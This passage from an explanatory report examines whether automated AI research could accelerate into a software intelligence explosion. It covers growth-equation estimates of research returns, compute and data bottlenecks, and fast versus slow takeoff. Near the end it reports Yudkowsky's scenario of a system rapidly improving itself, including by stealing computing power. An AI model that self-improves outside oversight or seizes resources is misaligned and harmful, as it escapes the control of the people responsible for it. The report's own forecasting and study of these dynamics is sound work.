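Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this reading was once defensible but argues that the internal models rule it out. METR's chart includes several models that Anthropic had not released, and they continue the steep climb after Mythos Preview. With them, the estimate rose from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic publication, to 1.9. Internal models also better reflect the current pace, because the public sees each advance only after a delay.

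The internal scores contain less information than the number of points on the chart suggests. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and score within two points of them, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. They are probably different versions of the same underlying models. dprkay thinks a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data about as well as METR's single change of slope. The internal models therefore make it hard to believe that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate, but a lasting acceleration of 1.6 times fits the published points as well as one of 1.9 times.

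Both figures describe performance on well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely that tracks general ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons implied by the capability index with those OpenAI and Google have measured on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the index's horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's measured horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations had suggested. Performance on messy work may simply lag behind benchmark performance by some months. But if the gap keeps widening, a doubling on the index will mean much less than a doubling in how quickly models become useful for research.

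### What to measure next

Most proposals for better tracking ask companies to define and publish things they could already measure. Redwood Research would like an outside organisation to survey employees and managers who understand the different meanings of uplift, and to ask them all the same precise question: how much faster would everyone at the company have to work without AI to be as productive as they are now? METR has recommended larger samples, finer answer options and other indicators that would give earlier warning.

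Kwa wants companies to measure the quality of code as well as its length, and to record how researchers divide their time. The time records would take little effort to keep and would be surprisingly useful. If coding has shrunk to a sixth of the working week, the rest of the job is the bottleneck, and faster coding will add little more. If coding has grown to most of the week, researchers are finding ways to replace other work with code.

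Anthropic's measure of how much research is led by AI is useful for spotting change, but there is no reliable way to convert it into an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Knowing how chips are allocated would also be informative. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment.

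The most direct measure would be the growth of what Anthropic has called compute multipliers, which express each software improvement as the extra training compute that would produce the same gain. An assessor who knew how fast these multipliers grew before and after October 2025 could separate software progress from the effect of larger training runs without relying on benchmarks. Companies could publish the ratio of the two growth rates without revealing their methods, but Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress, which suggests it considers even summary figures sensitive.

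## When self-improvement accelerates: returns to research effort

A company that has doubled its pace of progress with AI could speed up further, hold that pace or slow down again. Better AI systems supply more research labour, but every advance uses up some of the easier ideas. Most estimates of which effect would be stronger rely on a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Researchers now use it to study whether better software on a fixed stock of chips could cause an intelligence explosion, known as a software-only intelligence explosion.

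### The growth equation

Whitfill and Wu apply the equation to AI research. Leaving out computing power for experiments, it is

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^φ × *L*^λ

*A* is software quality, measured by how much work a given set of chips can do, so the same chips do twice as much when *A* doubles. The left-hand side, d*A*/d*t*, is how fast *A* is rising. *L* is the amount of research labour, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.

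The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others.

The exponent φ (phi) determines how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a fixed staff improves software by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0.5, that yearly percentage halves by the time *A* has quadrupled, because ideas have become harder to find. If φ were above 1, a fixed human staff would improve software by a larger percentage each year, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. With φ below 1, a company that relies on human researchers has to keep hiring to keep its software improving at the same rate.

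### When AI does all the research

Now suppose AI systems can do everything the researchers do. If the number of chips stays fixed, research labour depends on software quality, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. So *L* = *cA*, where *c* is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^φ × (*cA*)^λ = θ*c*^λ × *A*^(φ + λ)

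Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = θ*c*^λ × *A*^(φ + λ − 1)

The growth rate rises with *A* if the last exponent is positive, which means that progress accelerates if φ + λ > 1. Subtracting φ from both sides gives λ > 1 − φ. Since φ is below 1, we can divide by 1 − φ without reversing the inequality:

*r* = λ / (1 − φ) > 1

The returns to research effort, *r*, is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles once. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort quadruples software quality.

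When *r* is below 1, each improvement adds too little research labour to offset the greater difficulty of the next one, so software keeps improving but ever more slowly. When *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth continues at a constant percentage rate. When *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

If λ is 1, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

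| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 65 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.6 months | 28 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 7 days | 15 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times better in every row. With an *r* of 1.9, the time per doubling shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 16 months.

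This infinity is not a sensible forecast, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field treats it as one. The equation could describe a real period of acceleration and then fail as software approached some limit, just as exponential growth describes a young population of animals well even though the population eventually runs out of food. The equation also sets no minimum time for a round of research, so with enough researchers it would allow unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

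### Estimating r from past research

If research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort, but these growth rates are hard to measure.

The best data in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) come from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test proposed changes and estimate how much each update improves its play. The paper measures effort by the number of tests, and quality by the fall in computing power needed to play at a given strength. It estimates *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1.

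Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives central estimates above 1 for the returns to research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, but each estimate relies on a single average growth rate. Estimates for the US economy as a whole are around 0.3. Software research therefore seems to have unusually high returns, though perhaps not high enough for growth to accelerate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews this evidence and concludes that accelerating software growth is plausible enough to prepare for.

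In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of the returns to effort ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest and the only one clearly above 1, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

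### The AI workforce and a tenfold faster pace

Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on the number of tokens a developer can produce. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours. Treating that as one researcher's working day gives

10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20 million researchers

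Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. They assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's models and that all the chips are used for research. But even if 95% of the chips were still used to serve customers, there would be a million AI researchers under the central estimate, compared with the few thousand human researchers at frontier companies.

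To estimate how fast progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results, which gave λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01, or an *r* of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

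A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope the data are good enough to estimate *r* even if λ and φ cannot be separated. More realistic values of λ make the acceleration less sudden, but still dramatic. If *r* stays the same and λ is 1, progress takes 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. If λ is 0.55, the labour exponent in the Redwood Research formula, it takes about 40 months.

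The calculation is also conservative because it starts from today's pace, which assumes that replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers would not immediately speed up progress.

### How far the estimates could be wrong

Researchers measure effort poorly because ideas spread between fields. For instance, language models use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research, but a count of language papers omits that research. A broader count would usually show slower growth in effort, because a small new field can grow much faster than the larger body of research around it. This would raise the estimate of *r*.

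Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort more narrowly, using OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers since late 2022. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, these figures give an *r* of about 0.96 for language models, compared with 1.9 when effort is measured by published papers.

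A more basic problem is that, for many fields, Erdil and colleagues could not find any measure of research effort that explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort made no difference. More research must matter, but the available data are often too weak to show it.

Estimates of research output are also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given capability falls. These range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year when all parts of model development are included. If research effort grows about 2.4-fold a year, the lowest estimate implies an *r* of 0.5 and the highest an *r* of 2.7.

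Much of the measured progress may also have depended on larger amounts of computing power. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that puts efficiency gains at 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, compared with 1.5-fold for small models. During a software-only explosion, the number of chips would stay nearly fixed, so developers could not count on more computing power to increase the gains from such ideas. This is a good reason to think that past data overstate *r*.

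Most of the estimates also leave out post-training and better scaffolds, which have become more important, because they measure pretraining. Including these would raise *r*, but *r* cannot stay above 1 forever.

The equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, but only at a constant rate. In practice, some improvements run out. Developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than others, which could cause temporary growth spurts. By Amdahl's law, such a spurt ends once the parts that AI has not improved take up most of the computing time.

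A later fall in *r* would not necessarily prevent an explosion. If *r* stayed above 1 for ten doublings, software would become about 1,000 times better before progress began to slow. So how long *r* stays above 1 matters more than its value today, and past data are a poor guide to how long that will be.

### Before AI does all the research

The condition *r* > 1 applies once AI has taken over research completely. Before then, better software adds less labour, because some of the work still needs people. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply *r* by how much AI capabilities rise when software becomes more efficient, and by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

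They estimate that this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, the actual figure has been about 9%, according to a rough calculation from the uplift engineers report. If a company stopped hiring and buying chips, its progress would therefore slow, even with its current help from AI. Engineers have tended to overestimate their uplift, so the true figure may be lower than 9%, but Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that it has been rising.

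Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates efficiency, which is how much research AI can do per chip on tasks it can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform. The basic equation combines the two. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same total supply of AI labour has to cover more tasks. A lasting acceleration therefore needs returns above 1 for both.

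Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate is based on the growth of METR's time horizons, 46% of which Tadepalli attributes to software. Tadepalli also assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The 60% figure comes from the lengths of 96 benchmark tasks, and research may not follow the same pattern. For example, choosing a research direction might take an expert an afternoon but be harder to automate than a month of coding.

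Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, partly because the simulations leave out shortages of computing power for experiments. The simulations are more useful for showing that efficiency growth matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Developers could therefore settle much of the question by publishing how quickly their models are becoming more efficient.

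### How far it could go

An *r* slightly above 1 counts as an explosion in these models, but it might not look like one. In the basic equation with λ = 1, software has to improve by a factor of

10^(1 / (1 − 1/*r*))

before progress becomes ten times as fast. If *r* is 1.9, this is about 130, and getting there takes a little over a year. If *r* is 1.2, it is a million, which takes about three years. If *r* is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, it is about two quadrillion. Software would almost certainly reach a physical limit first, so the acceleration would be barely noticeable. A large explosion needs an *r* well above 1, a lot of room for improvement, or a big jump in labour at the start.

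Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to take all three into account in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means total progress at recent rates, including gains from ever larger training runs, although the explosion itself would have to come from software alone. Tadepalli lists their estimate of *r* as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

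The least certain part is how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden took the efficiency of the human brain as one reference point, then asked various people how much further software could go and had reviewers check the results. In a discussion of the work, Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. It would presumably also allow for limits closer than they assumed. The 60% and 20% are best read as informed guesses about the size of an explosion.

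The need to run experiments could also slow the process. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power for experiments is as important as its share of research spending suggests, all their estimates of *r* fall by two-thirds, to below 1.

### From many researchers to superintelligence

Even a very large explosion in this model is an explosion of research labour. The equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world.

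Software that makes training more efficient can lead towards superintelligence because it lets developers build more intelligent models with the chips they already have. If training becomes 100 times as efficient, a developer can build a model that would previously have needed 100 times as many chips. Software that only reduces the computing power needed to run a model lets the developer run more copies with the same abilities, which can help only if those copies discover better ways to train models.

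Chan and colleagues assume that, when training efficiency doubles, the resulting model is as useful for research as twice as many copies of the old one. They call this assumption potentially questionable, and it could be wrong in either direction. A slightly smarter researcher may be far more useful than a second researcher of the same ability, which would make acceleration easier. But a thousandfold gain in efficiency may also bring only a modest gain in intelligence. Ord regards the labour model as a kind of lower bound, because AI researchers could always switch from improving efficiency to improving intelligence if that helped more, though they would still have to find a way to do so.

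The gains would also have to spread beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the feedback loop needs only the narrow set of abilities that help to improve algorithms. AI systems could become far better than people at these, where results are quick to check, while a lack of suitable training data held them back in other work. The developer would then have millions of excellent AI researchers but no superintelligence. It could assign them to work on the missing abilities, but their progress would depend on how quickly they could get data and feedback from the outside world.

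## Limits from compute, data, hardware and time

The basic growth equation has only one input, research labour. But a developer also needs chips to test ideas, data to train on and months to train each model, and a much larger workforce does not directly supply any of these. Whether these shortages would stop an intelligence explosion or only slow it depends heavily on how well labour can substitute for computing power, which nobody has measured reliably.

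### How far labour can replace computing power

AI researchers usually cannot work out on paper which ideas will succeed, so they run experiments, and experiments use chips. Sceptics of a software-only explosion expect millions of AI researchers to end up queuing for the same machines. Others reply that better researchers would choose better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the failures early. Whitfill and Wu express both positions in one formula, a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

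*F* = (γ × *K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

*F* is research effort, *K* is research compute and *L* is research labour. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more labour can make up for a shortage of compute. At σ = 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, compute stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 2,

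*F* = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5² ≈ 30

If σ is 0.5,

*F* = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98

In the second case, no amount of labour could raise research effort above 2. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 5.9 | 22 | 29 |
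| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

The ceilings also depend on the weight given to compute. With σ at 0.7, the ceiling falls from 5 to 2.6 if compute has two-thirds of the weight, and rises to 13 if it has one-third.

Whitfill and Wu work out how the condition for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips depends on σ. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually make up for the missing chips, and the usual condition applies, that *r* is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition becomes (1 − γ) × *r* > 1, so with equal weights *r* would have to be above 2, which is higher than most central estimates. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if it would do so even with a fixed human staff.

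These conditions describe the long run. A σ of 0.83 fails the test, as does 0.5, but with a ceiling of 29, a great deal of progress could happen before reaching that limit.

### What the data from four companies show

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use 10^σ times as much of it per researcher. That is 100 times as much if σ is 2, and about three times as much if σ is 0.5.

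The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for compute.

Researchers may learn little about a frontier model by testing a tiny one, so they may need experiments close to frontier size, which take more computing power as frontier models grow. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu then replaced the second input, a company's raw computing power, with the number of such experiments it could run. Their estimate of σ was −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

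The same history supports both results because the two inputs had opposite price trends. The price of a calculation fell steeply while companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power, as if they were replacing labour with it. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages. Spending a growing share of the budget on something as it gets more expensive suggests that a company can't easily replace it with labour.

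Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%, a ratio of nine to one. The two sources may define research differently, and an error that stayed constant over the years would not affect σ. But estimates this far apart for a single year are a poor basis for measuring how the ratio changed.

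The first estimate is also less stable than it looks. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies a ceiling rather than an explosion. With equal weights that ceiling would be above 300, so the difference might not matter for a long time.

### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

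Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better software itself relieves the compute shortage. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is, so the condition for an explosion goes back to *r* > 1. The argument fails if each generation of models needs tests at its own scale, because experiments then grow in size as fast as efficiency improves, and the same chips can't run any more of them.

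Forethought responds that software progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which left room for fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the supply of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of frontier-size runs that the world's chips can support falls by 18% to 34% a year.

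This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but the worldwide number may be the wrong one to use. If the leading companies' share of all chips grew, the number of near-frontier experiments they could run may not have fallen.

Researchers can predict some results of large experiments from small ones by training a series of models of increasing size, plotting their errors against the computing power used, and extending the line. Chan and colleagues note that such extrapolations already work from very small scales, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier. Predicting how a known design improves with size is easier than telling which new idea will succeed. The Transformer's advantage is fairly small in small training runs, so researchers could easily have undervalued it after a single small test. A series of tests at increasing sizes might have shown the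 advantage growing. In Anthropic's automated research project, the method that scored 97% in the test setting did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

If researchers could learn as much from an experiment one-thousandth the size of a frontier run as from a full-size one, a company could run 1,000 times as many useful experiments on the same chips. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time gain like this does not change whether an intelligence explosion occurs. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that they could learn from an ever smaller fraction of a frontier run. TasteVal gives some support for this possibility, since Claude Opus 5.5 matched human experts with less than half the computing time, but those experiments all ran on a single chip.

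Sceptics have also borrowed values of σ from other industries. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, which with equal weights would cap software progress at about five times its present speed. Forethought finds any cap below ten implausible, because unlimited superintelligent researchers could improve every part of the software and design far better experiments. It adds that studies of manufacturing typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of workers to machines, and measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making every researcher as good as the company's best would speed up progress sixfold.

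These are reasonable objections to using factory data. But if the formula is unreliable for a millionfold rise in labour, it also can't show that compute would not be a bottleneck. Forethought's preferred range for σ, roughly 0.83 to 1, is a judgement about how fast progress could go, not a measurement. Within that range, the bottleneck's effect is modest at first but becomes large as labour increases. With 100 times the labour, effort is 5.9 if σ is 0.83 and 10 if σ is 1. With a million times the labour, it is 22 or 1,000.

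Forethought puts the chance of a large software-only explosion at 10% to 40%. It defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute counts better software as if it were more computing power.

### How companies could measure it

Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and list several ways to improve on them. The most informative would be an experiment in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compares their progress. This would be expensive, though the company could save money by varying the amount of AI labour. Ho and Whitfill likewise argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that new experiments would help more than further analysis of existing data.

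A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with more researchers, more compute, or both. Asking about a tenfold increase would separate the main positions better than asking about a doubling, though it would be harder to answer. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Ten times the labour would multiply research effort by 1.8 or 4.3, respectively.

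Companies could also publish how they divide their chips. AI systems that do research run on chips too, so a company that runs more of them may have fewer chips left for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share was probably tiny, but the growth suggests OpenAI considered the extra AI labour worth the chips.

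### Data and feedback

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Demonstrations by human experts will also become less useful once models outperform the experts. Developers therefore rely increasingly on synthetic data, which models generate, and on tasks where a machine can check the answer.

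AI research suits this approach because its results are often quick to check, while feedback in other fields may take much longer. A thousand successive rounds of feedback take 17 hours if each round takes a minute, but almost three years if each takes a day. Running tests in parallel helps only when one test doesn't depend on the result of another. Biology often requires slow, noisy experiments, and Anthropic points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

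A shortage of data is therefore more likely to keep an explosion narrow than to prevent one. Ord notes that the available data lack much of what people know but can't easily put into words, and much of the context in which they use that knowledge.

Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the analyst Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and another group who argue that most of it makes existing data go further. If Millidge is right, AI systems would have to automate the production of good training material as well as the design of algorithms. They have started building practice environments for reinforcement learning, but these are easiest to build where the answers are easy to check.

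### Training runs and other slow steps

Even with enough chips and data, a long training run delays the next generation of models. Suppose each generation takes three months of research and three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times faster, a generation still takes 3.3 months, so new models arrive only 1.8 times as often.

But each of those models could be a much larger improvement. Software efficiency has recently tripled about once a year, so fitting three years of progress into one would take a 27-fold gain. With a new model every three months, each would have to improve efficiency about 2.3-fold. Fitting ten years of progress into one year would require each model to improve it nearly 16-fold. Three-month training runs would therefore still allow a large acceleration, but they make the most extreme ones harder.

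Developers can also shorten training runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so developers could speed up both over time. With a fourfold gain in efficiency, a developer could train the same model in about three weeks instead of three months, but could not also use that gain to train a more capable model.

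Ord compares feedback loops of very different lengths. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, better pretraining takes months, and a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones advance too.

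Ord thinks that if the time per generation reaches a minimum, progress could accelerate while generations are getting shorter, then continue at a steady but much higher percentage rate, and finally flatten as it approaches some limit. The middle stage could still be extremely fast by human standards. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold progress back. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier developers to report how long their generations take, which would provide some of that evidence.

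Tasks that only people can do could also hold progress back, as Amdahl's law implies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will slow the rest, so it is hard to assess whether that condition will be met.

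### The slower loops through hardware

AI could also help to increase the supply of computing power. It already assists with chip design, and could help to invent better manufacturing methods or run factories. These feedback loops take years because manufacturers have to build and equip new plants, whereas developers can start using better software almost immediately.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The high figure for production makes sense because building a second factory of the same kind takes money, materials and labour, but no new discovery. All three figures are judgements about whether progress would accelerate, not how soon.

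Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain accelerating AI progress can sustain it together. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, better AI earns money, which buys more chips and data, which improve AI further. Under their assumptions, the strengths of the loops add up, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the total is above 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would not be enough alone, but the total would be 1.1 if extra training chips and data contributed 0.2 and extra chips for research contributed another 0.2.

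Davidson and colleagues model a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automate software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. As with the basic growth equation, the infinity only marks where the model stops being realistic. The simulation is more useful for showing that a little automation outside software can add a lot to the feedback.

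So far, there is little sign of the loop through the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The loop is more visible inside AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year. But investors still fund most of these companies' spending, so the supply of new chips depends heavily on how much investors expect AI to earn.

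That spending also cannot grow at such rates forever. If it started at 1% of the economy's output and tripled every year, it would exceed total output in a little over four years, unless the economy grew extremely fast. Falling chip prices would let computing power grow for longer, but only while prices kept falling.

Besides money, a data centre needs chips, which manufacturers have to fabricate and package with fast memory, and enough electricity to run them. A shortage at any of these stages limits total computing capacity. Anthropic lists chip fabrication, grid expansion and the speed of connections between chips as possible limits on AI progress, although it thinks a stall is unlikely. Opposition from local residents can also delay construction, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.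 Even so, the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months.

These supply limits matter most if σ is low, because developers would then need more chips to speed up their research, however many AI researchers they had. A chip supply growing 3.3-fold a year could support rapid progress, but probably not years of progress in a few months. If σ is above 1, a shortage of new chips would delay the hardware loops but would not prevent a software-only explosion.

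## Gradual or sudden: the dispute over continuity

Shortages of chips, data and time limit how fast AI could progress. Writers also disagree about whether AI systems would pass through many useful and visible stages on the way to superintelligence, or go from weak to overwhelming with little in between. They usually call these outcomes slow and fast takeoff, but the labels combine three claims.

- Capability rises without jumps, so each system is only slightly better than the last.
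- Capability rises slowly, so years or decades separate the important stages.
- Society gets warning, so people outside the AI companies see what is coming in time to act.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. For example, a smooth rise can be very fast. In the basic growth equation with an *r* of 1.9, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and the tenth takes seven days, with no jump anywhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains why the pace might change this way. Early AI systems speed up research a little, while later ones do most of the research themselves, so the last stages take much less time than the first. A slow rise doesn't guarantee warning, since developers can keep their best models private.

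### The critical-point argument

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates the case for a sudden change with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. He uses the pile as a simple example of a process whose output drives it further, without claiming that AI resembles uranium.

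The important number is *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. If *k* is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last, and one starting neutron leads to a limited total:

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

The total is 10 if *k* is 0.9 and 100 if *k* is 0.99. If *k* is above 1, the number of neutrons grows until something stops it. Fermi's team raised *k* by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled. A final pull took *k* to 1.0006. The level then doubled every two minutes, rising smoothly 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before the team shut the pile down.

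The pile was controllable only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A difference of less than 1% in *k* therefore separated a reaction people could manage from one they couldn't. Fermi knew the threshold because he understood the physics, and he could not have found it by extending a graph of past neutron levels. Yudkowsky thinks our understanding of AI is closer to that of someone who has only the graph.

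The requirement that *r* be above 1 is a similar threshold for AI research. Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns diminish so fast that reinvestment achieves almost nothing. For example, if performance rises with the logarithm of the work put in, a million units of work yield 13.8 units of improvement, and reinvesting them raises the result by about one part in a million. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually increases the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", one system improves itself quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computing power, without waiting for new chip factories.

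Yudkowsky expects the explosion, mainly on the evidence of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that the returns to improving a brain did not fall sharply. People also built science and industry without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI system could use its gains to improve its own thinking. However, Yudkowsky calls this account of evolution very oversimplified, and evolution is very different from a company training a model.

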